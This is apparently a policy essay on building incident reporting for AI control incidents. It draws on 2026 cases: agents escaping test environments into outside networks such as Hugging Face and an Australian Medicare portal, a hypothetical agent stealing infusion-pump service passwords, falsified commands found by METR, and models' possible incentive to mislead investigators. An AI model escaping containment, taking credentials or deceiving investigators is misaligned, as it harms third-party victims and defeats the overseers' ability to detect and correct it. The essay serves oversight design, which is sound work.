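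The Board did this without any power to compel evidence. If Microsoft had refused to answer, the Board could have done little more than say so in its report. Its independence was also limited. Members from industry could end up judging a competitor, and the deputy chair, who worked at Google, stepped aside from the Microsoft review. The executive order had directed the Board to begin with SolarWinds, an attack that involved failures by the government as well as by companies. The Board instead reviewed a flaw in widely used software and never reviewed SolarWinds.

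On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had breached at least nine American telecommunications companies, and had not yet reported its findings.

The stated reason was to avoid misusing resources. The order covered all of the department's advisory committees, so it's weak evidence that anyone wanted to suppress the telecoms inquiry. But that makes the case more worrying for anyone designing an investigator for AI, because a new administration's general order stopped an inquiry into one of the most serious intrusions in the country's history without anyone having to attack the Board or disagree with its findings.

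Congress could have prevented this by establishing the Board in law, with its own budget and duties. A statute isn't complete protection, since Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. But the NTSB kept its powers and staff, and it later faulted the FAA over the Potomac collision. An AI investigator would need protection from the president and from the companies it investigates. METR didn't have the latter at OpenAI.

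### Missing, duplicate and unused reports

It's usually impossible to say how many incidents go unreported, because if anyone has a full list, it is the criminals. From July 2022 the FBI spent about seven months inside the systems of the ransomware gang Hive, where it could see whom the gang had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hive is only one gang, though, and some of its victims may have told a regulator or an insurer instead.

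Companies that report an incident may have to do so many times. In 2023, a federal council counted 45 federal cyber-reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultant's account of a recent GAO panel, describes how a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, says "a lot of attention" has gone into making CIRCIA fit with existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The Act reduces the duplication a little by letting a company skip the CIRCIA report if it already gives another agency substantially the same information in a similar time and the agencies have agreed to share.

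Some duplicate reporting is justified because patients and shareholders need different facts at different times. It's much harder to justify three agencies collecting the same facts on three forms while engineers are still trying to remove the intruder.

The evidence on whether agencies use the reports is mixed. CISA says it sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 to organisations whose systems ransomware gangs had entered but not yet locked, mostly thanks to tips from researchers and companies. This is how the reports are meant to be used, although the figure doesn't show how many attacks the warnings prevented. CISA's automated exchange of threat data did much worse. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

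Staffing is part of the problem. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts because it had fewer people and less money. In September 2026 the agency was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If the CIRCIA rule had taken effect a year earlier, CISA might not have had the staff to handle the reports.

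### An agent in a hospital supplier's network

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a long programming task. Acting without instructions, the agent gets out of the test environment and into the network of a listed company that makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein. There it reads the passwords that engineers use to service the pumps and the records of 2,000 patients that the company stores for one hospital.

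This example assumes that the CIRCIA rule is in force roughly as CISA proposed it, and so covers makers of such pumps. The supplier's staff spot a strange login on Monday morning. By noon they reasonably believe that there has been a serious break-in, but they do not know that an AI was involved. On Friday the supplier's managers decide that the incident is material, because several hospitals have disconnected their pumps.

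| The supplier tells | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Noon on Thursday | Systems affected and how the intruder got in |
| Investors | Thursday of the following week | Nature, scope, timing and likely cost |
| The hospital whose records it held | Without unreasonable delay, 60 days at most | Which patients' records the intruder reached |

The hospital then has to notify the patients and the federal health department. Nobody demanded a ransom, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply.

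Most urgently, every hospital with these pumps needs to know that somebody has the service passwords. Neither the investor notice nor the privacy notice is designed to warn them. Unless their contracts require the supplier to tell them, the other hospitals depend on the supplier choosing to do so or on a quick warning from CISA.

The developer has to report much less. CIRCIA covers critical infrastructure, and AI isn't one of the 16 designated sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a former homeland security official who expects frontier models to be covered some day, perhaps as part of the IT sector. Even then, the Act would require the developer to report only incidents it had suffered itself, and this one happened to somebody else. The SEC rule likewise covers only a listed company's own systems and data. A lawyer could argue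 that the escape from the test environment was itself an incident on the developer's systems, but the SEC rule would require a report only if the incident mattered to the developer's investors.

The state AI laws probably don't apply either, because nobody was hurt. If the agent had changed a pump's settings and injured a patient, the developer would have had to report a loss of control. The developer is best able to tell the supplier who was in the supplier's network, but it has no clear duty to do so. The federal practices encourage it to tell the supplier and the government, but it can decline.

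If the developer does get in touch three weeks later, the supplier updates its report and CISA learns whose agent it was. CISA still doesn't know why an agent with a programming task broke into a pump maker, or whether the same model would do it again. The supplier can't answer either question, because only the developer has access to the agent's instructions, reasoning and training.

CISA's new form wouldn't prompt anyone to ask. According to Mascellino, it has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and it describes incidents using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how attackers behave. The supplier would correctly report a stolen password and a hacking technique. CISA could then warn other pump makers about that method of entry, while the developer could run the same test again with the same model.

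## How a reporting system for AI could be built

In the infusion-pump example, the company best able to warn the hospitals had no duty to warn anyone. Most proposals for AI incident reporting start by creating that duty. The fullest recent one comes from GovAI, which made seven recommendations in September 2026:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use.
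3. Have independent investigators examine the serious cases.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

These are mostly duties for companies and investigators. A president could receive every resulting report and still do nothing, so a complete system also needs duties for the government.

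### Near misses and internal use

A system that took reports of near misses and internal incidents would have covered the forbidden internet access at OpenAI in May 2026. Officials could probably handle the volume, although the usual objection is that they would receive too many reports. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. That suggests officials would have roughly 480 reports to read if all six signatories of the White House Accord had a similar number. By comparison, NASA receives more than 10,000 aviation reports a month.

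The comparison favors GovAI because it counts only the 80 cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to call a loss of control. Trivial uninstructed actions must be far more common. A sensible compromise would require developers to file a separate report within 72 hours when an agent defeats a control or reaches an outside computer, and to put lesser near misses in a quarterly list. New York will already require large developers to send a summary of internal-use risks about every three months, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and they could submit the list with that summary.

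Someone still has to draw the line between the two groups. One bill in Congress, described in a press release on Capitol Releases, would have the Commerce Department set reporting thresholds after consulting developers, academics and security experts. A department can correct a bad threshold much faster than Congress can, but it can also quietly raise one after lobbying, so the law should probably set minimum reporting requirements.

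### Who has to report

Bills in Congress mostly cover developers based on their size. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in July, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that cost at least $100 million in computing to develop. *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, gives the maximum penalty as $20 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

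If reporting rules apply only to developers above a certain revenue, they miss a laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing to sell. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act closes this gap because its basic reporting duties require no minimum revenue and start on the day a developer's training passes the computing threshold.

Size tests also miss most of the businesses that build and run agents. Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab, point out that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. In their memo to New York, they recommend incident reporting along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open model can't see incidents involving these agents.

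Matias and Zhang seem right about who holds the information, but requiring every business with an AI agent to report would burden thousands of firms that have no security staff. It would be more practical to require full reports from developers and large operators, and give everyone else a short voluntary form. Matias and Zhang also want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which matters most for small firms. When two companies share a test, as Google and its outside laboratory did, both should be liable until one of them has reported, so that neither is tempted to wait for the other.

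Victims can't report an AI incident if they don't know that an AI was involved. GovAI's proposal for better attribution would help, but a digital ID for each agent might not, because an agent that has bypassed its gateway may have bypassed the ID as well. An alternative is a lookup service. A victim would submit the time and address of a suspicious connection, and every large developer would have to search its own network records within a day. Hugging Face could have used such a service on 16 July, four days before OpenAI called.

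### When the clock starts

Hoefer finds at least three points from which a reporting deadline could run in the case of the false police tip, which Anthropic took about two months to detect. If the deadline ran from the event, companies would be punished for incidents they couldn't have known about. Starting it when an investigation is finished would let the company choose its own deadline.

New York starts the reporting deadline when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened, which is a good middle course. Starting it at the first automated alert would be stricter, but a company could then avoid deadlines by making its alarms less sensitive.

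An early deadline is tolerable only if the first report can be incomplete. The bill on Capitol Releases would let developers file an initial report and supplement it later, much as Europe's NIS2 directive does for cyberattacks. A developer might have to send the victim a few lines within 24 hours, the government a fuller notice within 72 hours, and both a root-cause analysis after a month. The first message should include whatever the victim needs to protect itself, even if it is only a suspicion, because a warning such as "Our agent may have taken passwords" is nearly useless a month later.

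A reporting deadline doesn't help with an incident that nobody has noticed, so the system also needs a requirement to look for incidents. It could, for example, require developers to review the outgoing network traffic of every training and evaluation run within 14 days.

### Which body receives the reports

Wei and Heim used nine case studies from other safety-critical industries to examine how reporting systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. A regulator can order a company to stop a test, but companies will send their reports through lawyers. Companies may tell more to an agency without that power, but the agency may be able to do less in response.

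In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) seems the least bad choice to receive incident reports. It doesn't regulate AI developers, it already warns companies about intrusions, and it has foreign counterparts it can contact. But it is short of staff and knows less about why models misbehave than CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, so CAISI should get a copy of each report for analysis. CISA would also need a duty to alert an agency that can issue orders when a danger is urgent.

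Companies would prefer to file one federal report instead of several state ones. That is reasonable if the states receive it automatically. California and New York passed their laws when Congress had passed none, and they would give up a lot if a federal office could withhold the reports.

### What evidence developers must keep

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The group was Republican and led by Iowa's attorney general, according to Park (2026), in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*. Their letter couldn't recover anything OpenAI had never recorded. GovAI's fifth recommendation would establish in advance which records developers keep.

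A useful minimum record would include the agent's instructions, its actions and written reasoning, the exact version of the model, the settings of the test environment, and every alert with the staff's response to it. An investigator could then rerun the test using the saved model and environment. The network records should be stored on a machine the agent can't alter. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. METR found falsified commands at OpenAI, so the concern is not only theoretical.

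Storage costs are a weak objection to keeping complete records. A billion runs a year, at ten megabytes each, would produce ten million gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing all of it would cost $200,000 a month, which a company with billions in revenue can afford. Privacy is a stronger objection, because customers' agents handle medical letters and bank details. The rule could require developers to keep complete records of their own tests, but to keep records from customers' agents only for a short period, which they would extend after an alert.

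### Who investigates

In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a federal Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would also study near misses and gaps in federal oversight. Like the NTSB, it would not assign legal fault.

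Subpoenas would remove the main weakness of METR's investigation, which was that OpenAI decided what METR could see. But Markey's bill covers only hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face may not qualify as either, and the Australian Medicare portal plainly doesn't. The false visa applications reached a federal website, but the State Department says nobody hacked it. A board for AI incidents should be able to investigate any serious control incident at an American developer, whoever the victim is.

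A bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days, inside an institute of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary and the heads of NIST and CISA would each choose members. That would be quick, but the board could hardly investigate why the department had ignored a warning, since the people concerned would have chosen its members. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported another proposal, this one backed by both parties.

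The FRONTIER Act would require companies in its top tier, roughly five of them, to retain a licensed private verification organisation for ongoing assessment. Unlike a board that arrives after an incident, this organisation would already know the developer's systems, but it would depend on the developer for its income. The organisation and the board could work together if the organisation had to open its files to the board.

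### What is published

Victims need details immediately, while other developers need the technical cause as soon as investigators are fairly sure of it. The public can wait a little longer, but California and New York promise only an annual summary without company names, which comes too late and leaves out too much. Removing names would do little to hide a frontier developer's identity anyway.

The government would publish details of each incident after a fixed delay of 90 days, following the custom for software flaws. It would report who was responsible, what the agent did, whom it affected and what the developer has repaired, but it could leave out any method of attack that still works. Publication would help with GovAI's last recommendation, on following up repairs, because journalists and rivals could ask why a promised repair was late.

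Published figures also need common definitions. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency will be unreliable until standards exist for incident reports and for the analyses that follow. Suppose one company reports 80 losses of control and another reports eight. The second may be ten times safer, or it may count only escapes to the internet, and insurers and ministers could not tell which from the figures alone.

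### Why a company might hide an incident

A safe harbour is a promise not to use a timely, candid report against the company that sends it, or to do so only in limited ways. Whether one is needed depends on what the company expects to happen if it does not report an incident.

Take an invented incident that would cost a developer $20 million in fines and $10 million in compensation. If it reports, it pays $30 million. If it hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that the truth comes out, and it then pays the $30 million plus a penalty for concealment. A company that cares only about money will report if

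0.2 × (30 + penalty) > 30,

which requires a penalty above $120 million. Now waive the fines for companies that report. Reporting costs only the $10 million in compensation, and a penalty above $20 million is enough. If whistleblowers and better tracing also raised the chance of discovery to 50%, reporting would be cheaper even without a penalty for concealment.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too low to matter in this example. The Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day would soon add up to enough, provided the company believed it might be caught.

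*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, combines protection from liability with something like a deposit. Developers would pay a sum when they joined a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. A company that paid in $50 million and recovered $10 million a year would lose the remaining $20 million if it was caught hiding an incident just after the third repayment. The possible loss shrinks each year, which weakens the deterrent. Requiring the company to keep the deposit topped up would avoid this.

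### What a safe harbour should cover

Protecting the report itself is safest. Regulators and plaintiffs shouldn't be able to use a company's early guesses about its own mistakes as evidence against it, or engineers will stop writing those guesses down. The government could also waive fines for an unintentional incident if the company reported it on time, warned the victims and kept the records.

The protection should stop there. Logs and emails that would exist without the report should remain available to courts. A company should still have to pay its victims, obey an order to stop a test, and answer for knowing or reckless conduct. It should lose the waiver if it lies, reports late, or has the same failure again because it never fixed the problem.

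Victims object to safe harbours because the developer usually holds the only proof of what happened to them. If a law protects everything in a report, a company can include its most damaging documents and then refuse to produce them. Keeping the underlying records available prevents this. Victims should also get the factual part of the report (what the agent accessed or changed, and when), while the company's analysis of its own errors stays protected. American courts treat the NTSB's reports in roughly this way.

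Prosecutors, by contrast, worry that the government will promise leniency before anyone knows how bad the conduct was, and that they will lose evidence they could have found themselves. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, testified to Congress in 1987 under a promise that prosecutors wouldn't use his words against him. A jury later convicted him, but an appeals court set the verdict aside in 1990 because the televised testimony might have influenced the trial witnesses. An AI law could cause the same problem if it barred prosecutors from using anything they learned because of a report, but not if it barred them from using only the report itself.

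States could also undermine a federal promise to protect reports. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over what his office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). If Marshall could use a report that federal officials had promised to protect, few companies would value the promise. Congress could require states to honor the protection and still leave them free to investigate, but state officials of both parties would probably resist even that.

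### California's suit as a test

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) calls the suit "sweeping". Bonta is relying on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the community at large. Both are older than the AI industry. He didn't need the reporting duty in SB 53, which state officials thought the Hugging Face break-in hadn't triggered.

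In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

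Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could count differently, for example by the number of people misled. Nuisance claims can also be expensive. In 2019, three companies settled a nuisance case over lead paint with ten Californian cities and counties for $305 million.

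Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and says that by mid-November the company had produced only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, adds that OpenAI allegedly withheld details about "the full universe of incidents". If developers had been required to report control incidents as they found them, the state would already have had a list, and the two sides could have focused on more useful questions.

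But the suit also shows why a company's lawyers might advise silence. OpenAI told the attorney general's office about the 80 cases, and the number became one of the most quoted facts in the case against it. Other developers will have noticed this, whether OpenAI volunteered the figure or gave it under legal pressure.

Most of the suit could still go ahead under the safe harbour described above. Bonta's claims about misleading statements would survive because they concern what OpenAI told customers and the public, and the demand for safer testing would survive too. OpenAI might have sought a waiver of fines for the Hugging Face break-in, since it called the victim on the day it made the connection. But staff had traced suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, and a court would have to refuse the waiver if it found their response reckless. Timely reports of the 80 cases would be protected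 from use as evidence, but the logs behind them would not. That result seems fair, though neither OpenAI nor Bonta would probably choose it.

The complaint also differs from OpenAI's chronology on how the company learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but in the chronology, OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials and then contacted Hugging Face. Someone with access to the alerts and call records could probably settle this small disagreement in an hour.

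### Staff as a channel

An employee can tell the government about an incident that the company has misjudged or decided to hide. SB 53 protects some staff who go to officials. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the person who used it every month. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A control incident often breaks no law, so an engineer who revealed trade secrets to report one might not be protected.

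OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows another gap. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave few further details.

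Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

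Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule because they thought safety required it. The case matters for the design of a reporting system because California's law protects disclosures to certain authorities, and METR is not one of them. A company can therefore invite in an investigator such as METR, assign staff to help, and later dismiss those staff over what they told the investigator, without the staff having any special protection.

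A better law would also protect disclosures to accredited investigators. If a company dismissed someone within a year of such a disclosure, it would have to show a labour tribunal that it would have dismissed them anyway. Companies also need protection, because a researcher who gives training secrets to a competitor may claim to be raising a safety concern. Protecting only disclosures to a fixed list of recipients would exclude most such disclosures from protection. Sharing material with other developers, as Balesni did, is harder to regulate, and the law could require people to do it through a forum with agreed rules.

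### Making the executive answer

The measures described so far improve the information a government receives. Five further duties would make it harder for the executive to receive a warning and do nothing about it. Each addresses some possible reasons for silence but does little about others.

| Duty | Reasons for silence it addresses | Reasons it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| One named agency must handle each report | Nobody in charge; warnings lost among false alarms | Disbelief, industry ties |
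| That agency must give a reasoned reply by a deadline | Division among advisers; lost warnings | A determined wish to do nothing |
| The legislature gets the report automatically | Blame avoidance, industry ties | Voters who reward only relief |
| An account becomes public after a fixed delay | Blame avoidance; voters who never hear about prevention | Fear of helping China, if officials can invoke secrecy |
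| A board the executive can't dissolve investigates | Industry ties, disbelief at the top | Anything that requires the executive to act |

The agency might have 30 days to reply, with reasons, that it will act, that it won't, or that it needs a specified amount of extra time. The transport secretary already has to answer NTSB recommendations within 90 days. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, a reply would have been due by 20 August, when the White House had still said little publicly beyond "monitoring" and "looking at controls".

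A deadline alone is weak, as CISA's overdue critical infrastructure rule shows. An automatic consequence would help, such as publishing the report immediately if the agency does not reply in time. An agency could still send a reply with no substance, but legislators would at least have a signed document to ask about.

The office that receives the reports should notify Congress directly, without waiting for the president's staff to approve the notice. In 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's leader. The law gave the acting director of national intelligence seven days to forward it to Congress, but he didn't. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told it separately.

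Notice to Congress works less well when the president's party controls the committees. Notifying the senior members of both parties would help, as would putting details that could aid attackers in a confidential annex.

DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed putting the department's review board into law. That would have made the board harder to abolish than one based on an executive order. But the board would still have been inside the department and set up by the secretary, so Markey's version gives it a stronger basis.

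Even so, a president can stop a board without dissolving it. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, under two presidents. Markey's board would be safer if members stayed until their successors took office and if professional staff could open investigations and publish factual findings while seats were empty. It would also need funding that a single year's budget dispute couldn't cut off.

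None of the five duties can change a president's mind. A president who thinks AI danger is a hoax can approve a reply that gives this as the reason. The evidence from 2026 suggests a divided administration with nobody clearly in charge. The duties would work best on that kind of administration, because they would give officials who wanted to respond a deadline and a legal excuse for doing so.

### Notice between governments

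AI agents cross borders as easily as other internet traffic, so the government of the country an agent came from will sometimes know about a foreign victim before the victim's own government does. A rule modeled on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident could require that government to tell the affected country immediately, give the suspected cause, and send corrections later. Each country would need one point of contact available at all hours.

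Among allies, reporting AI incidents to each other is mostly a matter of organisation. Between the United States and China it is harder and perhaps more important. If an American company's test agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might reasonably take the intrusion for espionage or preparation for an attack. An early message could prevent that misunderstanding, but only if the officials believed it.

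After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments need to agree on which incidents require a notice. A good first one would be an AI system entering the other country's systems without being instructed to, because reporting it requires neither side to reveal how its models work. Both governments should also agree that a notice isn't an admission of a hostile act.

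A channel also works only if the other government answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, its defence secretary asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. Regular test messages would make it harder to blame a refusal on a technical problem. The US government can pass on only what it knows, so it would have sent nothing through the channel about an escaped agent that its developer hadn't reported.

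### The Medicare breach under these rules

If the United States and Australia had adopted the reporting system before June 2026, a developer whose agent entered or tried to break into an outside system would have had 24 hours from reasonably believing this had happened to tell that system's owner and copy in CISA. CISA would have had a day to tell the other country's named contact, who would have had another day to tell the head of government's office. Parliament would have received a reasoned reply within 30 days of the first notice, and a public account would have followed within 90 days of that notice.

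OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, so the clock could start no later than that. The public announcement is dated in Australian time, and the other dates below ignore the time difference.

| Step | What happened | Under these rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 19 June |
| OpenAI knows | By 12 August | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 10 September; staff read it on 11 September | 13 August |
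| Australia's national cyber contact hears | 19 September | 14 August |
| Prime Minister's office hears | 19 September | 15 August |
| Reasoned reply to parliament | No such duty | 12 September |
| Public hears | 24 September | 11 November at the latest |

The agency would have heard four weeks earlier, and the Prime Minister's office five weeks earlier. The first notice would also have had to mention any credentials the agent might have taken, so Services Australia could have started replacing passwords in mid-August. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, could have asked Sam Altman about the breach when they met in early September.

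Under these rules, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would have gained the most time, because OpenAI could not have applied its private threshold. The attempts to get around the institute's access controls would have counted as a near miss with an identifiable target, so the institute would have heard about them in mid-August, almost six weeks sooner than it did.

The deadline for a public account would have made no difference, because Albanese announced the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*) seven weeks before these rules would have forced publication. Parliament might have made it public around 12 September, when the reply was due. But a government that had known since August and had already secured the portal would have felt less pressure to announce the breach before the company did, so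 it could conceivably have spoken later.

The rules would not have stopped the intrusion either. OpenAI would have owed CISA a report on the unauthorised internet access in May, about three weeks before the agent entered the portal. Acting on that report might have kept other agents offline, but the agent in the Medicare case was looking for published statistics, so it presumably had internet access as part of its task.

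Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI noticed would have depended on the duty to look. A review of outgoing traffic within 14 days would have shown someone the agent's visit by 3 July, eight days before the attack on Hugging Face began. That person would still have had to recognise what it was, which OpenAI's staff failed to do with a more obvious warning on 27 June.
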